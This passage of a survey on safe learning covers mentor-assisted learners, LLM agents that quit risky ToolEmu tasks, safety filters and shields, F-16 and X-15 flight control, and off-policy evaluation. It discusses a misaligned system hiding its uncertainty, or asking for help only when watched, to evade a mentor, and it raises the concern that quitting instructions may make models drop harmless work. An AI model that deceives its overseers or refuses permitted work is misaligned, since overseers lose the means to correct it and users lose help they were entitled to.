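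The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss decides which. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as quickly as local generalisation allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can differ from one section to the next, and a learner that asks for help in one section learns nothing about the others.

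Suppose L is 1, the run has a million steps, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. With 30,000 sections, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 60,000, and 1 in 120,000 on average. The learner knows the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 29,000, so it acts wrongly on about 480,000 steps. These risks add up to about 4, so its chance of survival is about e⁻⁴, or 2%.

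The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps. With 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each and make no further mistakes. With a million sections, a wrong action would do so little harm that the learner would have an 88% chance of surviving. But if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question keeps falling as runs get longer, a suitable number of sections exists for any long enough run. In a run of 100 million steps with 10,000 questions, a million sections reduce the chance of survival to about 4 in a million.

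### How complicated is the mentor?

The mentor in this proof follows thousands of unrelated rules. A real mentor's policy is probably simpler, and learning theory has two standard measures of how complicated a set of possible policies is.

The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a set of policies is the largest number of inputs for which the policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. For example, the policies "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1. For a single obstacle, some values of c lead to braking and others do not, but for two obstacles, at 20 and 40 metres, no value of c leads to braking only for the farther one. The mentors in the proof can have any combination of right answers, so with 30,000 sections their VC dimension is 30,000.

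The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force. The opponent chooses inputs one at a time and reveals the right action after each guess, but at least one policy must remain consistent with all the answers. For a list of 1,024 policies, the dimension is at most 10, because the learner can follow the majority of the remaining policies and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

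The braking policies have an infinite Littlestone dimension if c can be any number. Suppose the learner knows that it must brake at 20 metres but not at 40. The opponent chooses 30 metres and declares the learner's guess wrong, whatever it is. The opponent can then do the same at the middle of the remaining gap, and can repeat this forever.

Plaut and colleagues found an algorithm that is safe if the possible mentor policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, whatever order the inputs come in. It is also safe if the policies have a finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning they cannot concentrate too heavily in a small region. For example, the limit might be ten times as many inputs in any region as there would be if they were spread evenly. The opponent in the braking game would soon exceed this limit.

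### Combining Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm uses a standard method called Hedge, which gives every candidate policy a weight. When the learner sees what the mentor does, it reduces the weight of each policy that would have acted differently. If every disagreement halves the weight, a policy that has disagreed three times has one eighth the weight of one that has always agreed. If there are infinitely many candidates, the algorithm uses a finite list that approximates them.

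At each step, the learner asks the mentor with a small fixed probability and uses the answer to update the weights. Otherwise, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and checks the action that policy proposes. It does this by finding the most similar input in its memory on which the mentor took that action. If that input is too far from the current one, the learner asks the mentor and stores the answer. If not, it takes the proposed action.

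The stored case must involve the same action that the learner proposes. A learner that proposes to accelerate compares the present scene with scenes in which the mentor accelerated. Similar scenes in which the mentor braked do not count, however many there are.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the test for unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each one. Over a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, the learner departs from the mentor's policy about 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm sets the maximum distance at 1/10,000. If L is 1, each departure adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk, so together they add at most about 1%.

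For n dimensions, the bound on the added risk is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of questions is proportional to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Both the added risk and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question therefore go to zero as the planned run length T grows. The table gives these bounds for a million steps.

| Dimensions | Questions | Added risk |
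|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 251,000 | 6% |
| 5 | 534,000 | 28% |
| 10 | 720,000 | 52% |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks the mentor for help on most steps, and the bound on the risk is almost useless. The share of steps on which it asks would not fall to 10% until 10⁴² steps. These are worst-case bounds, so a learner may do better in an easier world. But inputs such as camera images have far more than ten dimensions.

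The learner must know the set of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to, but it doesn't need to know L. It also needs a lot of computing power. In the one-dimensional example, the finite list may contain 410,000 policies if the VC dimension is 1, and about 7 × 10¹⁶ if it is 3.

### When the learner's actions change its situation

Like standard online learning, this model does not penalise a learner for getting into worse situations. In their later work on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues (2025) instead start the mentor and the learner in the same state, let each act separately for T steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

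The proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. It starts with an ordinary algorithm that receives the right action after every step. Under the first reduction, the algorithm receives the right action only on randomly chosen steps. With about 32,000 questions in a million steps, it gets an answer on about one step in 32. If it would make one mistake while learning from those 32,000 answers, it makes about 32 over the whole run.

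The second reduction adds the test for unfamiliar inputs to make the algorithm safe when mistakes can be catastrophic. In one dimension, the new maximum distance is 1/1,000. If L is 1, each of the 32 mistakes adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the risk, so together they add at most about 3%.

The third reduction shows that any algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee also earns a high reward in an MDP, without any change to the algorithm. The guarantee applies to every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, so the proof can use payoffs that measure how likely an action is to lead to a particular set of states. The learner is therefore at most about 3 percentage points more likely than the mentor to be in a bad set of states at any step. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the learner loses at most about 32,000 points in a million steps.

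In general, the bounds on regret and on the number of questions are both proportional to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the averages per step go to zero as T grows. In the one-dimensional example, the new algorithm asks about a third as many questions as the 2024 algorithm, but its bound on the added risk is 3% instead of 1%. With ten dimensions, it may still need 534,000 questions.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that a learner can earn a high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and dangerous environment without resets. Unlike Kosoy's proof, it allows infinitely many states, but it guarantees only that the learner's performance will approach the mentor's. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure the distance between situations perfectly. They suggest data collected before deployment could greatly reduce the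 number of questions the learner asks.

### Human intervention and a misplaced coin

In an early experiment, a person, rather than the learner itself, decided when the learner needed help. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had someone watch a program learn Atari video games for about four hours and block its catastrophic actions. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

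The method prevented all catastrophes that were easy to recognise, without harming the learner's learning. Some more complex catastrophes still occurred because the learner found situations that fooled the second program. Saunders and colleagues calculated that the method would require an infeasible amount of human work in more difficult environments.

More recent experiments let the learner decide when to ask for help. Several use CoinRun, a game in which the player jumps over gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin elsewhere. The program ignored the coin and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the wall had earned the same reward, so the program had no information about which goal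 its designers intended.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such a program ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. The expert was another program, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers tried five ways of measuring the learner's uncertainty. All five improved its results, but it mostly asked after it had reached the wall, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random worked better, because some requests came early enough for the expert to guide it to the coin.

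Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector for unusual inputs, but it did no better than asking at random. To find out what was possible, they trained two further programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the game's image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the learner's internal representation of the game asked more often when there was no coin in view, and mainly near ledges. This suggests that the learner had not represented the coin at all, so no method that relied on its internal state could have detected that the coin had moved.

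In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), the expert took control for the rest of the level once the learner asked for help. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the sophisticated detectors again did no better than random asking, which here meant asking at the start of randomly chosen levels. Two simple methods worked best. In one, the learner asked when its preferred action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with the same fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to have asked at some point in a longer level. For example, with a probability of 1% per step, it would have a 39% chance of asking within 50 steps and a 95% chance within 300.

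This second method works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm and leaves time to ask. Plaut acknowledges that the method would not help if the wrong goal were dangerous, and suggests repeating the experiment in a game where the player dies at the wall.

### Letting a language model quit

Language models may have better information about when they need help. Plaut and other colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained for conversation gave inaccurate probabilities for their answers, but the probabilities were still higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. For instance, if a model always gives its right answers a probability of 90% and its wrong answers 80%, the probabilities are inaccurate, but having the model ask for help whenever the probability is below 85% would catch every mistake.

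In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would stop when a task became too risky. They used ToolEmu, a collection of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user's instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one task, the user asks the model to send all their bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

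Each of 12 models received three versions of the instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second allowed the model to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information. In the bitcoin example, the model guessed an address under the first two versions. Under the third, it stopped and asked the user which address was right.

Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The results for four of the models show how much the effect varied.

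| Model | Safety before | Safety with detailed instructions | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points of safety on average, while the six open ones gained about 0.15. Average helpfulness fell slightly overall, with a loss of about 0.10 points for the proprietary models, which quit more often, and a gain of about 0.04 for the open ones.

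A model that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points for safety, even if it quits immediately. The experiment does not show how often the same instructions would make a model abandon ordinary, harmless work, because every task contained a deliberate ambiguity and 11 of the 12 models averaged less than 1.2 out of 3 for helpfulness even without the option to quit.

It also lacks an important control. Plaut, a co-author, acknowledges that the improvement may come from telling the models to be careful rather than from letting them quit. He plans to test instructions that emphasise safety without mentioning quitting.

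The published figures suggest that quitting does not explain all of the improvement in safety. Llama 3.3 70B never quit when the instructions only mentioned the option, but its safety score still rose by about 0.10. GPT-5's score rose by 0.33 with the detailed instructions, while it quit 12% of the tasks. Quitting alone could explain that rise only if nearly every task it quit had gone from the lowest safety score to the highest. Chance may account for some of these differences, since each score is an average over only 144 tasks.

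### Slow, fallible and absent mentors

Even a learner that asks at the right moment may not get an answer in time. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres while it waits three seconds for a supervisor. If it needs another 25 metres to stop, it has to ask at least 85 metres before the danger. Plaut therefore recommends that a system follow a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, until help arrives. For a car, the fallback would have to be slowing down as soon as it asked.

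A supervisor can look after more systems if they ask for help less often. Suppose each system makes a decision every ten seconds, asks for help with 5% of its decisions, and takes up a minute of the supervisor's time with each question. One person can then handle about three systems, or 33 if the share of questions falls to 0.5%. These figures hold only if the questions are spread evenly. If a whole fleet of cars drives into fog, they may all ask for help at the same time.

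The mentor may also be wrong. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees compare the learner with the mentor, so a learner that copies a dangerous mentor can have no regret. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster at each step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and a learner with a regret of 1 percentage point has a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if nobody can fill this role, it may be better not to build the system. Their model also assumes that the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation, which may not be true of a tired or distracted person.

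Without a mentor, a learner can sometimes abstain in unfamiliar situations, as in Liaw and Plaut's algorithm. Plaut suggests that a learner might also learn from close calls. For example, a driver who narrowly avoids a collision discovers a danger without suffering any damage. Nobody has yet modeled this well mathematically. The usual assumption that similar situations have similar outcomes fits poorly, because a close call and a fatal crash are very similar situations with very different outcomes.

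### Would a misaligned system ask?

Asking for help might fail entirely with a misaligned system, one with goals its designers did not intend. If the system expected the mentor to stop it from pursuing those goals, it would have a reason not to ask. Plaut accepts that such a system would probably misreport its uncertainty.

He answers that asking for help should be part of the training that makes a system aligned. He does not propose it as a way to catch misaligned systems after deployment. He wants designers to build systems that are uncertain about their own objective. Such a system would have a reason to ask, because the mentor's answer would help it learn what it should do.

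This reply makes the outcome depend on whether training succeeds, which may be hard to verify. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines "goal-environment ambiguity" as a situation where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. A system that asks whenever it is uncertain and one that asks only when someone is watching could behave identically throughout training. Plaut describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as a critical shift of this kind.

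The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a fixed rule, rather than the learner's judgment, to decide when an input is unfamiliar enough to ask for help. The rule works even if the learner would prefer not to ask, provided the learner cannot change it or feed it false information. But the rule must also recognise the differences that matter, and in CoinRun, detectors for unusual inputs did no better than asking at random.

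## Can a separate safety mechanism catch the learner's mistakes?

Asking for help works only if somebody answers in time. When nobody can, engineers can use run-time assurance, which puts a simpler program, called a filter, between the learner and the world. The learner proposes an action, and the filter either passes it on or replaces it with a safe one. The learner can then make even potentially fatal mistakes, provided the filter catches them.

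*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes a control system split into a primary controller, which is designed for performance, and a filter, which handles only safety. The filter normally leaves the primary controller's commands unchanged.

Separating the safety filter from the learner is especially useful when the learner keeps changing. Each update weakens the evidence from the learner's own trials, but the evidence for the filter remains valid if the filter blocks every unsafe action regardless of what the learner proposes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. With a filter, engineers can use a new controller before they know how to verify it.

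### Shields built from written rules

If designers can write the safety rule in a formal language, a program can work out which actions obey it. A filter built this way is called a shield. Many shields use linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "next", "until" and "always" for describing sequences of events. For example, it can express the rule, from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that a system must never choose a certain action three times in a row.

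Suppose a learner controls the valve that fills a 10-litre tank. The tank must never overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. While it is open, the level rises by up to 2 litres per second. If the learner opens the valve at 5 litres, the level could reach 11 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore allows the learner to open the valve at 4 litres but not at 5. A program finds such limits by working backwards from an overflow and marking every state from which overflow might be unavoidable.

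Alshiekh and colleagues applied this method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones in every test scenario, and in most they learned better. One likely reason is that they waste less time on actions that end in failure.

The main reported weakness of shielding is that designers need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. If water can actually enter the tank at 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 4 litres may cause an overflow even though the shield works as designed.

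### Keeping a car within its stopping distance

A shield chooses among separate actions at separate steps, but a car's speed and position change continuously. Engineers often handle such systems with a control barrier function, which gives each state a number h. This number is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and discusses uses ranging from car safety systems to a robot that walks across stepping stones. In its simplest form, the filter allows only actions for which

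rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h,

where γ is a positive number that the designers choose. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At zero it may not shrink at all, so it never becomes negative.

Consider again a car that can brake at up to 8 metres per second every second. At speed v, it needs v²/16 metres to stop. If a wall is d metres away, the margin is

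h = d − v²/16.

If the car's acceleration is a, this margin changes at a rate of −v × (1 + a/8). With γ = 0.5, the condition becomes a ≤ 4h/v − 8. The table shows the limit for a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 60 | 4 |
| 65 | 40 | 0 |
| 45 | 20 | −4 |
| 25 | 0 | −8 |

If the learner proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter allows it at 85 metres. At 65 metres the filter holds the speed constant, and at 45 metres it brakes at 4 m/s². The required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver, because the margin includes the stopping distance.

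### A fighter jet with a hostile pilot

For an aircraft, a formula for the safe region is much harder to find. Engineers can instead choose a backup manoeuvre they trust and repeatedly simulate it from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated manoeuvre stays within every limit and ends in a safe condition, the present state is safe.

Some filters switch completely to the backup when danger is close. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) describes one that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the leading cause of death in F-16 accidents. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up, even if the pilot has lost consciousness. But an abrupt switch takes control away from the pilot and may interrupt the task, so the paper introduces a more gradual system called Guardrails.

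Guardrails simulates a level 180-degree turn and calculates the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

where λ = exp(−β × margin) and β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 1, the backup has a 5% share of the command at a margin of 3, a 50% share at a margin of 0.7, and complete control at zero.

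In September 2024, the researchers tested the system on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below 18,700 feet and above 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between those limits. In another, the system turned the aircraft parallel to the edge of a forbidden area and kept it parallel while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the area.

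Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 scenarios, but the flights also revealed weaknesses. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed as the balance of control between pilot and backup kept shifting. In some tests it also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the researchers suggest adding further limits to prevent this.

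A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for a faulty learner, but 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, by the exact form of the rule of three. Most of the case for Guardrails therefore rests on its mathematical proof, which applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind. Independent tests would be useful, because Singletary runs a company that develops such systems.

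### The X-15 accident

The X-15, an experimental rocket plane of the 1960s, flew from dense air, where a small movement of the tail has a large effect, to the edge of space, where the tail has almost no effect. Two of the three X-15s had fixed control settings that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive system that continually adjusted its gain during flight. Gain is how strongly the controls react to an unwanted movement. At a gain of 0.5, for example, an unwanted roll of 10 degrees per second produces 5 degrees of tail movement.

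The best gain depends on the air. If the gain is too low, the aircraft corrects itself slowly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and causes another in the opposite direction. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a set size. The system did not need accurate advance knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and pilots preferred it to fixed settings for flights out of the atmosphere.

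It also had a dangerous fault. A large or rapid command from the pilot could hide the small oscillation the system relied on, so the gain rose too high. The control surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as they could move, and the swinging sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a violent correction in pitch could leave no capacity to control roll. NASA describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

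*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, flown by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system. Warning lights came on, and the data reaching the ground became erratic. During the climb, the aircraft slowly drifted off its heading, and Adams did not correct the error. The ground controller repeatedly told him he was in good shape, the last time 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

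The aircraft came out of the spin after about half a minute and went into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system made the control surfaces swing between their limits at maximum speed. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams died. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

Barshi and colleagues blame the untested probe, not the adaptive system, for setting off the accident, and they think Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first signs of trouble. But they conclude that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if he had switched the adaptive system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. He had an extremely heavy workload and apparently forgot. A simple device that switched to a low fixed gain whenever the control surfaces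 kept moving at full speed might have turned off the adaptation for him, although the aircraft might still not have recovered from the dive.

The 64 earlier flights without a loss were weak evidence that this would not happen. By the exact form of the rule of three, they were compatible with losing the aircraft on up to 4.6% of flights. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace flight to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The control system for NASA's Space Launch System rocket nonetheless borrows from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

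### Learning the wind in 12 minutes

Modern adaptive systems can use neural networks, which have far more adjustable numbers than the X-15's controls had. Changing all of them in flight would be slow and could make a drone unstable. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by doing most of the learning before the flight.

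They flew a drone in a wind tunnel for two minutes at each of six wind speeds from 0 to 22 km/h. From these 12 minutes of data, a neural network learned a set of features that describe how air pushes on a moving drone. The network stays fixed in flight. The controller adapts only a short list of coefficients, which it uses to combine the features into a predicted force:

force = feature 1 × coefficient 1 + feature 2 × coefficient 2 + …

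If the features are 2 and 1 and the coefficients are 0.5 and 1, the predicted force is 2 newtons. If the drone measures 3 newtons, the controller adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. It also adjusts them based on the drone's distance from its planned path, and it repeats the whole calculation 50 times per second.

The features must not depend on the particular wind in the training data. A drone leans into the wind, so the network could learn to recognise each training wind from the lean and fail in a new one. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and trained the first to produce features that made this as hard as possible.

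They then flew the drone in a figure of eight and compared Neural-Fly with a standard controller and two adaptive ones, L1 and INDI. The table gives the average distance from the planned path in centimetres.

| Wind (km/h) | Standard | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 15.1 | 9.9 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 30.6 | 14.7 | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 43.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 10.1 | 8.7 |
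| Varying, 22 to 39 | 28.2 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including one about twice as strong as any in its training data. It did almost as well with features learned from a different, lighter drone. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and winds of up to 17 km/h, its average error was 7.5 centimetres.

The drone also flew through gates with about 10 centimetres of clearance, in winds averaging 11 km/h. In winds of 43.6 km/h, an average error of 8.7 centimetres would use up most of that clearance, so the drone would probably hit a gate eventually.

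Neural-Fly has a proof that the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks exponentially until it is below a bound, which depends on how well the features describe the true forces, how noisy the measurements are, and how strong the wind effects are and how quickly they change. The proof therefore covers imperfect learning and changing winds. However, to guarantee that the drone will stay within 10 centimetres of its path, engineers would need reliable numbers for all the quantities that determine the bound.

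O'Connell and colleagues also leave flight near the motors' limits to future research. This gap is important because the X-15's fatal oscillation occurred when its control surfaces were already moving as fast as they could. A drone in a violent gust may likewise need more thrust than its motors can produce.

Limiting what the controller can change makes its behaviour easier to predict, but Neural-Fly has no separate filter that checks for obstacles. A cautious designer would add one, since a drone that follows its path perfectly will still crash if that path leads into a wall.

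### When a filter has the wrong model

A filter that is correct on a dry road can fail in the rain. Suppose the car's filter assumes braking of 8 m/s², but a wet road reduces it to 5 m/s². At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the wall, the filter calculates that the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. Even with the brakes fully on, the car actually needs 40 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

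Designers can have the filter assume a worse road, but the car will then be slower on every road. In fog, a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 30 metres, it can drive at 22 metres per second if the filter assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared, at 17 if it assumes 5, and at 11 if it allows for ice and assumes 2. A filter that never let the car move would prevent every crash, but the car would be useless. Guardrails has a milder version of this problem, since it began to intervene fairly far above the altitude floor.

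A filter can also measure the danger wrongly. To calculate its margin, the car needs the wall's position, which it often gets from a camera and a neural network. The National Academies warn that such vision systems will never be perfect, because images can be ambiguous and machine learning makes more mistakes in unusual situations. The car may depend on the same unreliable vision to detect that it has left the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies recommend allowing for this uncertainty. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and check again as it gets closer.

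Sharing sensors between the learner and the filter is especially dangerous. Suppose the learner makes a potentially fatal mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the filter misses one such mistake in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a crash happens once in a million hours. But if a tenth of the learner's mistakes come from a camera fault that also blinds the filter, a crash happens about once in 10,000 hours, or 100 times as often. Similarly, one electrical disturbance on the X-15 affected both its controls and its instruments. A filter should therefore have its own sensors and power supply wherever possible.

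Finally, the filter has to act early enough for the backup to work. A delay in detecting the wall uses up stopping distance, just as waiting for a mentor's answer does. Designers can subtract the longest expected delay from the margin only if they know how long it is.

### Software agents and advice

These methods are well suited to preventing collisions and loss of control, because engineers can measure distance and speed, physics limits how fast they change, and there is usually a backup such as braking or turning away.

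Some actions by software agents also fit this pattern. A shield could block any payment above $500 or the deletion of any file that has no backup. Such rules are exact, and a program can check them before the action takes effect. A software filter may also have more time than one in a vehicle, because most payments can wait an hour for a person to approve them.

Other harms are much harder to put into a rule. In the bitcoin task described earlier, a payment to either address would have satisfied a limit on amounts, and the right address depended on what the user meant. A barrier function can also track a car's shrinking distance from a wall, but a software agent may be one command away from a serious mistake all day, with no shrinking margin to measure.

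Advice is even harder to check, because the harm depends on what someone does with it, perhaps weeks later and where no sensor can detect it. The same information about a drug dose may help a nurse and harm a person in crisis. Refusing to answer is not always safe either, since a person with chest pain may need an answer immediately. The National Academies point out that it is unclear how to specify formally even that an image contains a car, and "harmful advice" is a much vaguer concept.

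Developers can train a filter on examples instead of writing an exact rule. Peng and colleagues retrained a jailbreak filter for language models, and Saunders and colleagues trained a program to block catastrophes in Atari games, but both systems missed some dangerous cases. Developers have to judge a learned filter mainly by testing it, so a clean record is limited evidence that the filter is safe, just as it is for the learner.

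## Can dangerous behaviour be found before a system is used for real?

Engineers look for dangerous behaviour before deployment in simulators, in calculations based on old records, and in laboratories where people try to provoke failures. Failures in these settings do no harm, and engineers can collect far more evidence this way than by waiting for accidents, but they then need a reason to believe that the evidence applies to the real world.

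### Training and testing in a simulator

Engineers usually prepare a program for real use by varying the simulated conditions, a technique called domain randomisation. For each run, the simulator randomly picks new values for quantities such as friction, weight and sensor delay.

If every simulated car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, for example, the program may learn to brake too late for a real car that can manage only 5. If the simulated cars cover the range from 5 to 8, the program can learn to leave enough room for the weakest brakes, or to test the brakes early and adjust. This training still doesn't cover an icy road, where the car might manage only 2.

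Varying the conditions doesn't guarantee safety even within the simulated range, because training usually maximises the average reward. Suppose 1% of the simulated roads are icy and the program cannot tell which. Driving fast gains an extra point on a dry road but loses 50 points on an icy one, because the car crashes. Fast driving still gains 0.49 points per trip on average, so the program learns to drive fast even though it will crash on the icy roads.

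The gap between simulator and reality also weakens any safety claim. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's probability for any outcome is wrong by at most g. Over T steps, simulation and reality then diverge with a probability of at most T × g, so

real risk ≤ simulated risk + T × g.

If a trip has 1,000 steps and g is 1 in 10,000, the second term is 10%. A simulated crash risk of one in a million is then almost useless as a guarantee. To reduce the second term to one in a million, g would have to be one in a billion. Even if engineers could spot every divergence, by the rule of three they would need 3 billion real steps without one to show that g is that low.

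Most errors in a simulator are harmless, so the real risk is usually far below this bound. The F-16 tests described earlier revealed a small error in the model of the controls, but engineers only learned how much it mattered by flying the aircraft.

### Judging a new policy from old records

Real records avoid the simulator's errors, but they show what happened under the old policy. Estimating how well a new policy would have done is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For each record, the weight is the product, over all its steps, of

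(probability that the new policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that the old policy takes it).

The estimate is the average of weight × total reward over all the records.

Suppose a clinic used to toss a coin each day to choose between a high and a low dose, and now wants to use its records to evaluate always giving the low dose. In one-day records, each low dose gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each high dose gets a weight of 0. Only about one ten-day record in 1,024 contains ten low doses, and it gets a weight of 1,024. With 1,000 ten-day records, there is a 38% chance that none matches the new policy, and the estimate is then zero however good the policy is.

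The estimate is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the task. The table gives the variance of the estimate from a single record, assuming every patient earns a total reward of 1. The last column is for a new policy that gives the low dose 60% of the time.

| Days | Always the low dose | Low dose 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.48 |
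| 30 | 1.1 billion | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 50 |

Old records are therefore most useful for evaluating small changes or short tasks. They also contain no information about what happens after an action that nobody took. Importance sampling in effect gives such an action zero reward, which is cautious if rewards are never negative. But if the records measure harm instead, it in effect counts the action as harmless, which can make the new policy look safer than it is.

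### Returning "no solution found"

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calculates a lower bound on a policy's expected reward that holds with a chosen probability, because an unbiased estimate is not enough when a bad policy could hurt someone. The method caps very large weighted rewards. When rewards are never negative, a cap can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid.

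In the ten-day example, 1,000 records are too few for this method to show with 95% confidence that the new policy earns anything. If the policy truly earns 1, showing that it earns at least 0.9 would take about 900,000 records.

The same researchers use the bound to choose policies in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one promising policy, then tests it on the rest. If the lower bound is above a minimum set by the user, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found", and the user can keep the old policy.

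The separate test prevents the algorithm from choosing a policy that only looks good by chance. If it tested 100 bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time.

Repeated updates cause a similar problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that the chance of accepting a bad policy over any number of rounds was at most twice the chance allowed in one round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrected this limit to k times the one-round chance for k rounds. With a 5% risk per round, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. A system that updates 100 times would have to allow only 0.05% per update to keep the total at or below 5%, and each update would then need more data.

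The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. Users can replace the cautious bound with a standard statistical test that needs less data, but this requires another assumption about how the average of the estimates varies.

### Adjusting insulin doses

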